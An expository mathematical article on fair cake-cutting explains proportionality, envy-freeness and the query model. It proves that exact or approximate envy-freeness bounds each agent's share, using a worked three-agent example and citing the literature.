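# Proportional cake cutting and why approximate envy-freeness implies approximate proportionality

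## The cake-cutting model and the 1/n criterion

Fair cake-cutting is the problem of dividing a single resource fairly among people who value its parts differently. The cake stands for any divisible resource, such as a plot of land, broadcast time or hours on a shared computer. The two main standards of fairness are proportionality and envy-freeness. A division among n people is proportional if each person thinks their own piece is worth at least 1/n of the whole cake, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's piece.

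Two people can divide something fairly by having one cut and the other choose. In the introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, Alan Taylor traces this method to the Bible, where Abram and Lot divide land, and to Hesiod's *Theogony*, where Prometheus sorts meat into two piles and Zeus picks one. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century political theorist, introduced the cake. In the early 1940s, the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked how three people should divide a cake. Mehra and Psomas (2025) mention in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* that he was in hiding at the time. His colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a method that works for any number of people, and Steinhaus published it in 1948. All three took a fair share to mean a proportional one.

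### The cake and the agents

In the modern model, the cake is the interval [0,1], to be divided among n agents. A piece is a finite union of intervals, so an agent may receive several separate slices; a connected piece is a single interval. An allocation gives each agent i a piece A_i, and no two pieces overlap. A complete allocation gives out the whole cake. In an incomplete allocation, the part not yet allocated is called the residue.

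Agent i also has a valuation v_i, a function that assigns a number v_i(X) to each piece X. In the standard model, v_i satisfies four conditions.

The values v_i(X) are nonnegative, so no one considers any part of the cake a nuisance. They are also additive, meaning that v_i(X ∪ Y) = v_i(X) + v_i(Y) whenever X and Y are disjoint. Additivity excludes, for example, a buyer who wants a strip of land only if it is wide enough to build on. A later section covers what goes wrong with such buyers.

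The valuations are also nonatomic, which means that no single point of the cake has any value. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in their Harvard course notes, *Cake Cutting*, state the condition in the form that protocols use: for any connected piece X and any fraction λ between 0 and 1, some connected piece inside X is worth exactly λ·v_i(X). A cake with an indivisible cherry violates this condition. If two people each place 0.6 of the cake's value on the cherry, whoever doesn't get it receives at most 0.4, so no proportional division exists. Nonatomicity also means that it doesn't matter who owns the endpoint of an interval, as Brams, Feldman and colleagues point out in *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions*.

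The fourth condition, v_i([0,1]) = 1, only sets the scale of agent i's values. Multiplying all of an agent's values by a positive constant doesn't change any of her comparisons, so Aziz (2026) omits the condition in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*.

One example will serve throughout. The cake has three equal thirds, chocolate on [0, 1/3], vanilla on [1/3, 2/3] and lemon on [2/3, 1]. Each agent's value is spread evenly within each third, and Ann, Bo and Cy value the thirds like this:

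| | Chocolate | Vanilla | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Bo | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Half of the vanilla is therefore worth 0.17 to Ann, and a tenth of the lemon is worth 0.05 to Cy.

A running total is often easier to work with than the valuation v_i itself. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, write F_i(t) for agent i's value of everything to the left of the point t. This function starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls or jumps. It determines the whole valuation, since v_i([a,b]) = F_i(b) − F_i(a). Ann's running total is 0.60 at the end of the chocolate and 0.94 at the end of the vanilla.

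Few people could write down such a function for a real cake, but the theory needs only preferences between pieces that meet four conditions. Taylor recounts that the economist David Gale found the first three behind the known step-by-step protocols. An agent can divide any piece into any number of parts that she finds equivalent. If she prefers one piece to another, she can trim the better one until the two are equivalent. And if she prefers piece 1 to piece 2 and piece 3 to piece 4, where 1 and 3 do not overlap, then she prefers 1 and 3 together to 2 and 4 together. The fourth condition, which allows the preferences to be represented by numbers, is that whenever she prefers some piece to nothing, she could cut the entire cake into finitely many parts that she likes less than that piece. Preferences that meet all four conditions always come from an additive, nonatomic valuation with total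 1. The numbers in the table can therefore be read as a record of which pieces Ann prefers to which others, and they need not measure how much pleasure cake gives her.

### Two kinds of question

The valuations are private. A referee who knew all of them could calculate a fair division, but Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, stress that the referee starts out knowing nothing about them and must collect enough information to be sure that a division is fair. Asking everyone to report their whole valuation function is impractical. Hoefer and Varricchio, in *The Cake-Cutting Problem*, observe that writing one down might take infinitely many bits, and Acharya and de Raaij imagine a party at which each guest has to announce a number for every inch of cake.

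So the referee asks two kinds of small questions. An evaluation query, Eval_i(x, y), asks agent i for her value of the interval [x, y]. A cut query, Cut_i(x, α), gives her a starting point x and a target value α, and asks for a point y such that v_i([x, y]) = α. Cy answers Eval(1/3, 1) with 0.80. Ann answers Cut(0, 0.77) with the middle of the cake, since all the chocolate and half the vanilla are worth 0.60 + 0.17 to her. The name "cut query" is slightly misleading because the agent doesn't cut the cake yet. Arndt, Moseley and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, suggest picturing her marking it instead.

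These are called Robertson–Webb queries, after Jack Robertson and William Webb, who first attempted a formal model in the 1990s. Woeginger and Sgall refined and named the model in the 2000s in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*. The subject had gone half a century without a formal model. Arndt and colleagues explain that anyone can present a protocol by describing it, and that a formal model is needed only to prove that no protocol could use fewer queries. Such a proof must specify in advance which queries a protocol may use.

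The details still vary from author to author. Some cut queries have more than one right answer. An agent who puts half her value in the chocolate, half in the lemon and none in the vanilla between them could answer Cut(0, 1/2) with any point of the vanilla. Mehra and Psomas take the leftmost such point, while Aziz allows any of them and proves a bound that holds whichever the agent picks. Authors also differ on where the referee may ask. Mackenzie and Suzuki let evaluation queries begin and end anywhere; in the restricted version, which Brânzei and Nisan use, the referee can evaluate only at points that an earlier cut query produced. Whether a query may start in the middle of the cake hardly matters once valuations are additive, because the referee can evaluate [a, b] with two evaluations from the left end, F_i(b) and F_i(a), and can replace Cut_i(a, α) with Cut_i(0, F_i(a) + α). Protocols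 are compared by the number of queries they use, without counting the referee's computation between queries, so a query bound measures how much the referee must learn rather than how long the arithmetic takes.

Cut-and-choose takes two queries. Suppose only Ann and Cy share the cake. The referee first asks Ann for Cut(0, 1/2). She values the chocolate third at 0.60, so she reaches 0.50 five sixths of the way through it, at 5/18, or about 0.28. The referee then asks Cy for Eval(0, 5/18). Cy values the chocolate third at 0.20, so the answer is 5/6 × 0.20 = 1/6. Since this is less than 1/2, Cy gets the rest of the cake, from 5/18 to 1, which is worth 5/6 to Cy. Ann gets the left-hand piece, which is worth exactly 1/2 to her.

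With the roles reversed, Cy marks the point 2/3, where chocolate and vanilla together reach 0.50, and Ann takes the left-hand piece, which she values at 0.94. The chooser does better in both versions, but only because the cutter marks an honest half. If Ann cuts and knows Cy's tastes, she can mark a point just short of 2/3. Cy then values the right-hand piece at slightly more than one half and takes it, leaving Ann with nearly 0.94. Query bounds usually assume truthful answers, but the proportionality guarantee holds even when Ann cuts strategically, since Cy still gets more than half the cake by Cy's own valuation. Taylor treats this as part of the meaning of "protocol", requiring that every participant have a way of playing that secures a satisfactory piece even if all the others conspire against her.

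### Proportional and envy-free

An allocation is proportional if, for every agent i,

v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n.

Without the scaling to 1, the right-hand side would be v_i([0,1])/n, agent i's own value for the whole cake divided by the number of agents. Both sides of the inequality come from the same person's valuation. To check whether her share is proportional, Ann needs to know only what fraction of the cake's value her piece has for her and how many agents there are. She does not need to know Bo's and Cy's valuations or how they split the remainder, so she could run the test before the rest of the cake was divided. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) notes that the parties do not have to agree about what is valuable, or know one another's preferences, for each to get a share that is fair in their own estimation.

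The threshold 1/n is also the highest that a protocol can guarantee to every agent, whatever their valuations. If all n agents have the same valuation v, the values v(A_1), ..., v(A_n) in a complete allocation add up to 1, so they cannot all exceed 1/n. The criterion sets only a minimum, and when valuations differ, every agent can receive more than 1/n, sometimes much more, as Cy's 5/6 and Ann's 1/2 showed.

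Envy-freeness is a demand about pairs of agents. An allocation is envy-free if

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for all agents i and j.

Cut-and-choose gives each person a piece that she considers at least tied for the best, which is more than Steinhaus had asked for. The physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern noticed this and asked in 1958 whether larger groups could have the same. Taylor adds that economists usually credit the idea to Duncan Foley's work of 1967. To check whether she has such a piece, Ann still consults only her own valuation, but she now needs her values for all n pieces instead of just her own, and she has to know exactly who got what.

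For two agents and a complete allocation, proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent, since a piece worth at least one half to Ann is worth at least as much to her as the rest. With three agents, a proportional allocation can still leave someone envious. If Bo gets the chocolate part of the example cake, Ann the vanilla and Cy the lemon, then Bo values his own piece at 0.50, Cy values hers at 0.50, and Ann values hers at 0.34. All three values are above 1/3, so the allocation is proportional. But Ann values Bo's chocolate at 0.60, so she envies him. Bo and Cy each have their favourite flavour and envy no one.

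To remove her envy, let Ann and Bo split both the chocolate and the vanilla evenly and leave the lemon with Cy. Three cuts do it, at 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3. Bo takes the interval from 1/6 to 1/2, which is half of the chocolate and half of the vanilla in one connected piece. Ann takes the other half of each, in two separate slices. The three agents value the three pieces as follows:

| | Ann's piece | Bo's piece | Cy's piece |
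|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Bo | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

No row contains a number larger than the one for that person's own piece, so the allocation is envy-free. It is also proportional, with own values of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.50. The next section proves that every complete envy-free allocation is proportional. The improvement lowers Bo's value from 0.50 to 0.40, but Bo still has a proportional share and envies nobody.

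That claim depends on the allocation being complete. Brânzei and Nisan remark that throwing away the entire cake is trivially envy-free, since nobody receives anything for others to envy, whereas no such trick achieves proportionality.

### Equal size, equal value and perfect division

Unless the cake is uniform, equal lengths are neither sufficient nor necessary for proportionality. If the example cake is cut into its three thirds and Ann gets the lemon, she has exactly a third of the length but values it at only 0.06. When she shared the cake with Cy by cut-and-choose, she got only 5/18 of the length but valued it at half the cake.

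A division is equitable if all agents assign the same value to their own pieces, so that v_i(A_i) = v_j(A_j) for all i and j. An equitable division need not be proportional. If a cake is half chocolate and half lemon, and the person who values only chocolate gets the lemon half while the person who values only lemon gets the chocolate half, both value their pieces at 0. This division is equitable but as far from proportional as possible. Cut-and-choose tends to fail in the opposite way. Nautilus' *All Is Not Fair in Cake Cutting and Math* describes a cutter who gets exactly 50 percent by her own valuation while the chooser gets 75 percent by his, which is proportional and envy-free but not equitable.

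Equitability also assumes that utility can be compared between people. Brams and colleagues point this out in a footnote, and note that under envy-freeness each agent compares only her own values. The same is true of proportionality. In the division that gave each agent one flavour, Bo and Cy both reported 0.50. If Cy instead counts in units that make the whole cake worth 10, the lemon is worth 5 to Cy, and Bo and Cy are equally well off only if Cy's 10 means the same as Bo's 1. Setting both totals to 1 assumes that it does. The change of units doesn't affect whether the division is proportional, because Cy's proportional share rises from 1/3 to 10/3 and the lemon is still worth 1.5 times that share.

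A perfect division is the most demanding of these ideas, because every agent must value every piece at exactly 1/n. In the example, cutting each flavour into three equal strips and giving each agent one strip of each produces a perfect division. Since value is spread evenly within a flavour, Ann values each piece at 0.20 for its chocolate, about 0.113 for its vanilla and 0.02 for its lemon, which adds up to 1/3. Bo and Cy also value each piece at 1/3. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proved in 1946 that a perfect division always exists, even when tastes vary along the cake in more complicated ways, but his theorem gives no procedure for finding one. A perfect division is proportional, envy-free and equitable, but it gives each agent only the minimum that proportionality allows. Ann, Bo and Cy would each get more than 1/3 from the division in which Ann and Bo share the chocolate and vanilla and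 Cy keeps the lemon.

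## Why envy-freeness implies proportionality and the converse fails

An agent who envies nobody values her piece at least as much as the average piece. When n pieces make up the whole cake, that average is 1/n, so every complete envy-free allocation is proportional. Acharya and de Raaij write this proof as a short chain of inequalities for a single agent i, and reading it line by line shows where each assumption is used.

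| Line | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every agent j | i envies nobody (for j = i the two sides are equal) |
| n·v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_1) + ... + v_i(A_n) | sum of the n inequalities above |
| n·v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_1 ∪ ... ∪ A_n) | additivity |
| n·v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i([0,1]) | completeness: the pieces make up the whole cake |
| n·v_i(A_i) ≥ 1 | the scale of v_i |
| v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n | division by n |

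In the envy-free division of the example cake, Ann valued the three pieces at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Three times the value of her own piece is 1.41, which is more than the pieces' total value of 1. She would get exactly 1/3 only if every inequality in the first line were an equality, that is, if she valued all three pieces the same, as in a perfect division.

The table uses only v_i, so the argument applies to each agent separately. If Ann envies nobody, she has a proportional share even when Bo and Cy are both envious. The proof doesn't use nonatomicity, so it also works for indivisible goods. The third line requires only subadditivity, which is weaker than additivity and means that the whole is worth no more than the sum of its parts. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) accordingly states the implication for subadditive valuations.

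Caragiannis, Lai and Procaccia give another version of the proof in a footnote to *Towards More Expressive Cake Cutting*. If agent i valued every piece at less than 1/n, her n values would add up to less than 1, which additivity and completeness rule out. So some piece is worth at least 1/n to her, and by envy-freeness she values her own at least as much.

This version adapts easily to a cake with more pieces than agents. A lemma in *Waste Makes Haste* (2015) states that if a cake is cut into M pieces and each agent receives one of her favourites among all M, then each agent gets at least 1/M. With three agents and four pieces, everyone gets at least a quarter, even though one piece goes to nobody. This requires the agents to like their own pieces at least as much as the leftover one, which envy-freeness alone doesn't guarantee.

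### The best piece and the average piece

The two criteria look more alike when both compare an agent's piece with the other pieces. In a complete allocation, the other n − 1 pieces are together worth 1 − v_i(A_i) to agent i. Proportionality requires n·v_i(A_i) ≥ 1. Subtracting v_i(A_i) from both sides and dividing by n − 1 gives

v_i(A_i) ≥ (1 − v_i(A_i)) / (n − 1).

The right-hand side is the average value, to agent i, of the other agents' pieces. This is one case of a lemma that Chèze (2025) proves in *Between proportionnality and envy-freeness*. A proportional share is therefore at least as good as the average of the others' pieces, while an envy-free share is at least as good as the best of them. Envy-freeness implies proportionality because the best piece is never worse than the average, but the converse fails because the best can be much better.

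With two agents, envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent, because the only other piece is both the best and the average of the other pieces. The two directions rely on different halves of additivity. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* shows that envy-freeness implies proportionality for subadditive valuations, and that proportionality implies envy-freeness for two agents with superadditive valuations.

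With a third agent, an allocation can be proportional without being envy-free. When each agent had one flavour, Ann valued her own vanilla piece at 0.34, just above the 0.33 average of the other two pieces, but she valued Bo's chocolate piece at 0.60.

### How much envy can remain

Ann's envy of Bo was 0.26. To see how large such a gap can get, suppose that agent i has a proportional share and envies agent j. Their pieces don't overlap, so v_i(A_j) is at most 1 − v_i(A_i), and therefore

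v_i(A_j) − v_i(A_i) ≤ 1 − 2·v_i(A_i) ≤ 1 − 2/n.

Agent i's envy reaches this bound when her piece is worth exactly 1/n to her and agent j holds everything else she values. With ten agents, her piece is worth 0.1 to her and agent j's is worth 0.9, so her envy is 0.8. The bound is 0 for two agents and 1/3 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

All the agents can be in this position at once. In the counterexample that Acharya and de Raaij give for three or more agents, each agent values her own piece at 1/n and the next agent's at (n − 1)/n, where the first agent counts as next after the last. Everyone's share is proportional, and everyone's envy is the largest that a proportional division allows. The division is also very inefficient, since everyone would get (n − 1)/n if each agent took the next agent's piece.

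Such envy can arise only when the agents have different valuations. If they all share one valuation, every piece in a complete proportional allocation is worth exactly 1/n, so nobody envies anybody.

A similar calculation limits how many people an agent can envy. Suppose she envies k others. Their pieces are together worth at most 1 − v_i(A_i) to her, so her envy, added up over all k of them, is at most

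1 − (k + 1)·v_i(A_i) ≤ 1 − (k + 1)/n.

For k = n − 1 this is zero, so an agent with a proportional share can't envy everyone else. Lindner and Rothe (2009) prove this in *Degrees of Guaranteed Envy-Freeness in Finite Bounded Cake-Cutting Protocols* and show that she can envy all but one of the others. For ten agents, their construction gives her a piece worth 0.10. She values one other agent's piece at 0.02 and the remaining eight at 0.11 each, so she envies eight agents, but each by only 0.01. Proportionality alone guarantees only ten envy-free pairs out of the 90 ordered pairs of agents, one for each agent.

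### Recutting the rest of the cake

Although proportionality allows a lot of envy, it is equivalent to a weaker kind of envy-freeness. In *Knowledge, Fairness, and Social Constraints*, Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues (2018) consider agents who know what they received but not how the others divided the rest. They call an allocation epistemically envy-free if, for every agent i, there is some way to redistribute everything outside A_i among the other agents so that i envies nobody. The redistribution may differ for each i, and the other agents may envy someone under it.

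For a complete allocation of a cake with additive, nonatomic valuations, epistemic envy-freeness is the same as proportionality. Suppose first that v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n. The rest of the cake is worth 1 − v_i(A_i) to agent i, which is at most (n − 1)/n. Because her valuation is nonatomic, she can go through the rest from left to right and mark off n − 1 parts of equal value. By additivity, each part is worth

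(1 − v_i(A_i)) / (n − 1) ≤ 1/n ≤ v_i(A_i),

so she would envy nobody if the other agents received one part each. For the other direction, suppose that some redistribution of the rest leaves her without envy. She still has A_i, and the new allocation is complete, so the proof at the start of this section gives v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n.

Eklavya Sharma proves the first direction in an online note and adds that it also holds for connected pieces, but this fails when the cake is an interval. Suppose one of three agents values the cake uniformly and holds [1/2, 5/6], which is worth exactly a third. The rest consists of [0, 1/2] and [5/6, 1]. If each of the other two agents must receive a single interval, one of them gets [0, 1/2], and the first agent envies that person because the piece is worth half the cake. A circular cake avoids the problem because the rest is a single arc.

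The equivalence also fails for indivisible goods. If one of three agents values her own goods at a third of the total and a single other item at the remaining two thirds, her share is proportional, but she envies whichever agent holds that item. Aziz and colleagues show that epistemic envy-freeness is strictly stronger than proportionality in this setting.

### A guaranteed share or no better alternative

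Ann values her vanilla at 0.34. If Bo and Cy each had half the chocolate and half the lemon, she would value each of their pieces at 0.33 and envy neither of them. Her complaint about the original division is therefore about how Bo and Cy split the rest of the cake. People disagree about whether that is a complaint about fairness.

In *Existence and Computation of Epistemic EFX Allocations*, Caragiannis, Garg and colleagues (2022) report the main philosophical argument against requiring envy-freeness, which is that someone who has received her due share should not be concerned with what others have. They add that checking only her own share also respects the others' privacy.

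They also show that a trade between two people can make a third person envious. In one of their examples, three people divide nine goods without envy. The third person values her own goods at 25 and each of the other two bundles at 22. The first two people then trade some goods with each other, and each now values their own bundle at 120 instead of 102. The third person now values the first person's bundle at 40 and envies it, although her own goods haven't changed. Her share is still proportional, because 25 is more than a third of the total of 69. The same numbers would work for nine segments of a cake.

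A guaranteed share is also useful before the division begins. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2019), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, study the welfare a participant can secure whatever the others prefer. They argue that this guarantee matters more to her the less she knows about the others' preferences and the less she likes risk. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) shows that any algorithm that always gives everyone an acceptable share can be the basis for a game with stable outcomes, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every stable outcome of that game gives everyone an acceptable share.

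On the other hand, the case with ten agents is hard to defend. One agent has the same right to the cake as everyone else, but she gets a tenth of it while another agent gets nine tenths. The fact that 0.1 is her due share doesn't explain why the other agent should get more. Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn (2026), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees*, separate two questions: whether an agent gets enough of what there was to divide, and whether she can be satisfied that nobody else's bundle is much better. A complete envy-free allocation of a cake settles both questions, but for indivisible goods, a good answer to one may leave the other open.

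Removing envy may still make some people worse off and nobody better off. Bo and Cy each fall from 0.50 to 0.35 if the referee recuts the chocolate and lemon to satisfy Ann, who still has 0.34. The problem is this way of removing envy, because the envy-free division in the previous section raised Ann's share to 0.47, lowered Bo's by 0.10 and left Cy's at 0.50.

Envy-freeness has some experimental support. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018), 131 people divided cakes with computer players and saw, after each round, what every piece was worth by their own valuation. More than 80 percent considered the envy-free procedures fair, against fewer than half for procedures that are only proportional. Participants often misreported their preferences, which created envy under both kinds of procedure, but less under the envy-free ones. The fairness ratings are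 weaker evidence than they seem, because the envy-free procedures rated were all for two people, where the two criteria coincide, while the proportional ones were for three and four people. Separate questions covered the three-person envy-free procedure, which participants knew as "Super Fair".

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked people online to imagine themselves as pirates sharing treasure they couldn't cut up. Envy-free allocations did significantly better than proportional ones when people were asked whether they wanted to swap bundles with another pirate, but the difference was not statistically significant when they were asked whether their own bundle was acceptable. The first result is expected, since asking about swapping is close to asking about envy. The second suggests that people thinking about their own share may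 not care much about the extra protection of envy-freeness.

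## How a bound on envy becomes a bound on each agent's share

Many protocols find allocations in which some envy remains but none of it is large. An allocation is ε-envy-free if

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) − ε for all agents i and j,

and ε-proportional if v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n − ε for every agent i. Since the whole cake is worth 1, ε = 0.01 allows an agent to think that somebody else's piece is better than hers by one percent of the cake. Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting*, define both conditions this way. They argue that approximate fairness should be enough in practice, because real goods are rarely continuous and nobody can really get exact fairness anyway.

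Every complete ε-envy-free allocation is ε-proportional. The exact proof added up n inequalities, in which agent i compares her own piece with each of the n pieces. A tolerance lowers the right-hand side by ε in n − 1 of them, but makes no difference when she compares her piece with itself. The sum is now (own derivation)

n·v_i(A_i) ≥ 1 − (n − 1)ε,

and division by n gives

v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n − (n − 1)ε/n.

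An agent can therefore fall short of 1/n by at most ε/2 if there are two agents, and by almost ε if there are many.

No better bound is possible. For four agents and ε = 0.04, the formula gives 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. Suppose the cake is cut into quarters, and each agent values her own quarter at 0.22 and each of the other three at 0.26. Each agent's values add up to 1, and she envies every other agent by exactly 0.04. The same construction works for any n and any ε up to 1/(n − 1) if each agent values her own piece at the bound and every other piece at 1/n + ε/n.

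The possible loss hardly changes once the group is large, but the proportional share keeps shrinking. At ε = 0.01, the bound gives these figures (own calculation):

| Agents | Proportional share | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed share | Guaranteed part of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3333 | 0.0067 | 0.3267 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0090 | 0.0910 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1% |

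With a hundred agents and ε = 0.01, in the worst case an agent values her own piece at 0.0001 and each of the other 99 pieces at 0.0101, or 101 times as much. To guarantee everyone at least 99 percent of a proportional share, ε must be at most 0.01/(n − 1), which is about 0.0001 for a hundred agents.

The bound reaches zero at ε = 1/(n − 1), and for any ε at or above this value, an ε-envy-free allocation may leave an agent with nothing. For four agents this value is 1/3, which is also the tolerance of an algorithm for connected pieces in *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019). A knife moves across the cake from left to right. Whenever the piece to its left is worth 1/3 to a waiting agent, that agent takes the piece and leaves. When the knife reaches the right-hand end, one of the agents still waiting gets the remaining cake, or if nobody is waiting, it goes to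 the agent who took the last piece.

Nobody's envy exceeds 1/3. An agent who took a piece has at least 1/3, so any other piece is worth at most 2/3 to her, and she envies it by at most 1/3. An agent who never took one values each piece that others took at 1/3 or less, and the leftover at less than 1/3. But if four agents all value the cake uniformly, three of them take a third each and the fourth gets nothing. With ten such agents, the allocation is still 1/3-envy-free, even though seven get nothing.

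For three agents and ε = 1/3, the bound guarantees each agent only 1/9, but this algorithm gives each at least 1/3. The agents still waiting value each piece given away at no more than 1/3, so what remains is worth at least 1/3 to the last agent. The bound is for the worst ε-envy-free allocation, so a particular protocol may do much better.

### Tolerances that scale with the piece

An additive tolerance is a fraction of the whole cake. A multiplicative tolerance is a fraction of the piece that an agent envies. Barman and Kulkarni (2022), in *Approximation Algorithms for Envy-Free Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, work with both. For a number α above 0 and at most 1, an allocation is α-envy-free if

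v_i(A_i) ≥ α·v_i(A_j) for all agents i and j.

With α = 1/2, no agent thinks another agent's piece is worth more than twice her own. The allocation is exactly envy-free when α = 1.

Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness in Graphical Cake Cutting*, prove the corresponding bound on shares, although they write the factor the other way up, as 2 instead of 1/2. If agent i's own piece is worth x to her, each of the other n − 1 pieces is worth at most x/α. The pieces make up the whole cake, so

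1 ≤ x + (n − 1)x/α,

which rearranges to

v_i(A_i) = x ≥ α/(α + n − 1) ≥ α/n.

The last step holds because α is at most 1. For three agents and α = 1/2, the bound is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. An agent who values her own piece at 0.2 and each of the other two at 0.4 meets the bound exactly, so this bound is tight too. The simpler bound α/n gives only about 0.167.

A multiplicative tolerance gives a much better guarantee than an additive one in large groups. With α = 0.99, everyone gets at least 99 percent of a proportional share, whether there are three agents, ten or a hundred. It also ensures that every agent gets a piece she values, since an agent who valued her own piece at zero would have to value every other piece at zero too. It doesn't depend on the scale of the valuations, whereas an additive ε has a fixed meaning only after each agent's value for the whole cake is set to 1.

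Barman and Kulkarni's algorithm for connected pieces can simultaneously achieve an additive tolerance ε of 0.251 and a multiplicative tolerance α of 0.499. For two agents, the additive tolerance guarantees each agent about 0.37 of the cake, and the multiplicative tolerance about 0.33. For three agents, the guarantees are about 0.17 and 0.20. For ten, the additive tolerance guarantees nothing, while the multiplicative tolerance still guarantees about 0.053, roughly half a proportional share (own calculations).

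The two tolerances can also rank the same agents differently. Goldberg and colleagues mention an agent who values her own piece at 1/4 and someone else's at 3/4. Her additive envy is 1/2, and her piece is worth a third of the one she envies. In the uniform example with four agents, the agent who gets nothing has a lower additive envy, 1/3, even though her share is worth zero times any other agent's piece.

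A multiplicative bound on envy can be converted into an additive one. If an allocation is α-envy-free, an agent's own piece and the piece she envies are together worth at most 1 to her, so the envied piece is worth at most 1/(1 + α). Yuen and Suksompong conclude that her additive envy is at most (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is 1/3 when α = 1/2. For bounding shares, the direct calculation is preferable because converting first can give a weaker bound. With three agents and α = 1/2, the conversion guarantees each agent a share of only 1/9, while the direct calculation gave 1/5.

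In the other direction, an additive tolerance ε below 1/(n − 1) implies a multiplicative one with α = (1 − (n − 1)ε)/(1 + ε) (own derivation). The worst case is again the agent whose piece has the smallest possible value. With four agents and ε = 0.04, α is 0.22/0.26, or about 0.85. When ε is 1/(n − 1) or more, no positive α is guaranteed, which is why Barman and Kulkarni describe the multiplicative envy under the 1/3-envy-free algorithm as unbounded.

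The summation is also useful for indivisible goods, where envy-free allocations may not exist. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2018), in *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness*, let each agent ignore one good in each other agent's bundle before comparing that bundle with her own. If her bundle is then worth at least α times each of the others, she gets at least α/(n − 1 + α) of her maximin share. Her maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into n bundles and taking the worst one.

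The guaranteed fraction is the same for goods as for cake, but for goods it is a fraction of the agent's maximin share rather than of the total value. An agent can divide a cake into n parts of equal value, so her maximin share is 1/n of the cake, and exact envy-freeness guarantees her all of it. For goods, α = 1 guarantees only 1/n of the maximin share. In one case of the tight example, three agents with identical valuations divide two goods worth 10 each and five worth 0.5 each. One agent gets a single small good, and each of the others gets a large good and two small ones. Ignoring the large goods, she has half as much as either of them, so α = 1/2. Her maximin share is 2.5, because she could put the large goods in separate bundles and all the small ones in a third. She receives a fifth of that share, which is about 2 percent of the total value.

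### Average envy

A single tolerance for all pairs treats one large envy as if there could be n − 1 of them. Suppose instead that agent i's envy of each agent j is at most ε_ij, where the tolerances can all be different. The same summation gives (own derivation)

v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n − (sum of ε_ij over all j ≠ i)/n.

For a given number of agents, an agent's guaranteed share depends only on the sum of its envy tolerances towards the others. With ten agents, a tolerance of 0.09 towards one agent and zero towards the other eight guarantees a share of 0.091, and so does a tolerance of 0.01 towards each of the nine.

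If envy can be negative, the inequality becomes an equation. Let e_ij = v_i(A_j) − v_i(A_i), which is below zero when agent i prefers her own piece. In a complete allocation, these differences add up to 1 − n·v_i(A_i) over all n agents, so

v_i(A_i) = 1/n − (sum of e_ij over all j)/n.

The amount by which an agent falls short of 1/n is therefore her average envy, counting zero for herself. An allocation is ε-proportional if and only if no agent's average envy is above ε. When each agent had one flavour of the example cake, Ann envied Bo by 0.26 and preferred her own piece to Cy's by 0.28. Her total envy is 0.26 − 0.28 = −0.02, so her share is 1/3 + 0.02/3 = 0.34.

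This also explains how the agent who values her own piece at 1/4 and another agent's at 3/4 can be better off than the empty-handed one. If there are four agents, the other two pieces are worth nothing to her, so two differences of −1/4 cancel her envy of 1/2, and she has exactly a proportional share. The empty-handed agent envies each of the other three by 1/3, with no negative differences to offset this.

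The average must be taken over all agents. In *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes*, Tucker-Foltz (2021) studies agents who compare their pieces only with those of their neighbours in a social network. An allocation is locally proportional if each agent values her own piece at least as much as the average of her neighbours' pieces. This is the same as ordinary proportionality when all agents are neighbours of each other. Otherwise, neither property guarantees the other, except when nobody has any neighbours.

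In one of Tucker-Foltz's examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row, and agent 1 knows only agent 2. Agent 1 values only the leftmost quarter of the cake, and she gets a quarter of that quarter. Agent 3 gets the rest of it, and agent 2 gets none. Agent 1 does not envy agent 2, but her share is 1/4, below the proportional 1/3. Her envy of agent 3, whom she does not know, is 1/2. Bounding an agent's envy towards only some of the others gives no useful bound on her share if her envy towards the rest can be large.

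### From shares back to envy

For two agents, a bound on shares also gives a bound on envy. If agent i values her own piece at 1/2 − ε or more, she values the other piece at 1/2 + ε or less, so her envy is at most 2ε. Conversely, if her envy is at most 2ε, the additive bound guarantees her a share of at least 1/2 − ε. So ε-proportionality and 2ε-envy-freeness are equivalent for a complete allocation between two agents (own derivation).

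With three or more agents, the earlier limit of 1 − 2/n on an agent's envy rises to 1 − 2/n + 2ε if her share can fall short of 1/n by ε. Yuen and Suksompong prove the corresponding multiplicative bound, which is 1 − 2β/n for an agent who gets a fraction β of her proportional share. Neither bound is small when there are many agents, even if the shares are very close to 1/n.

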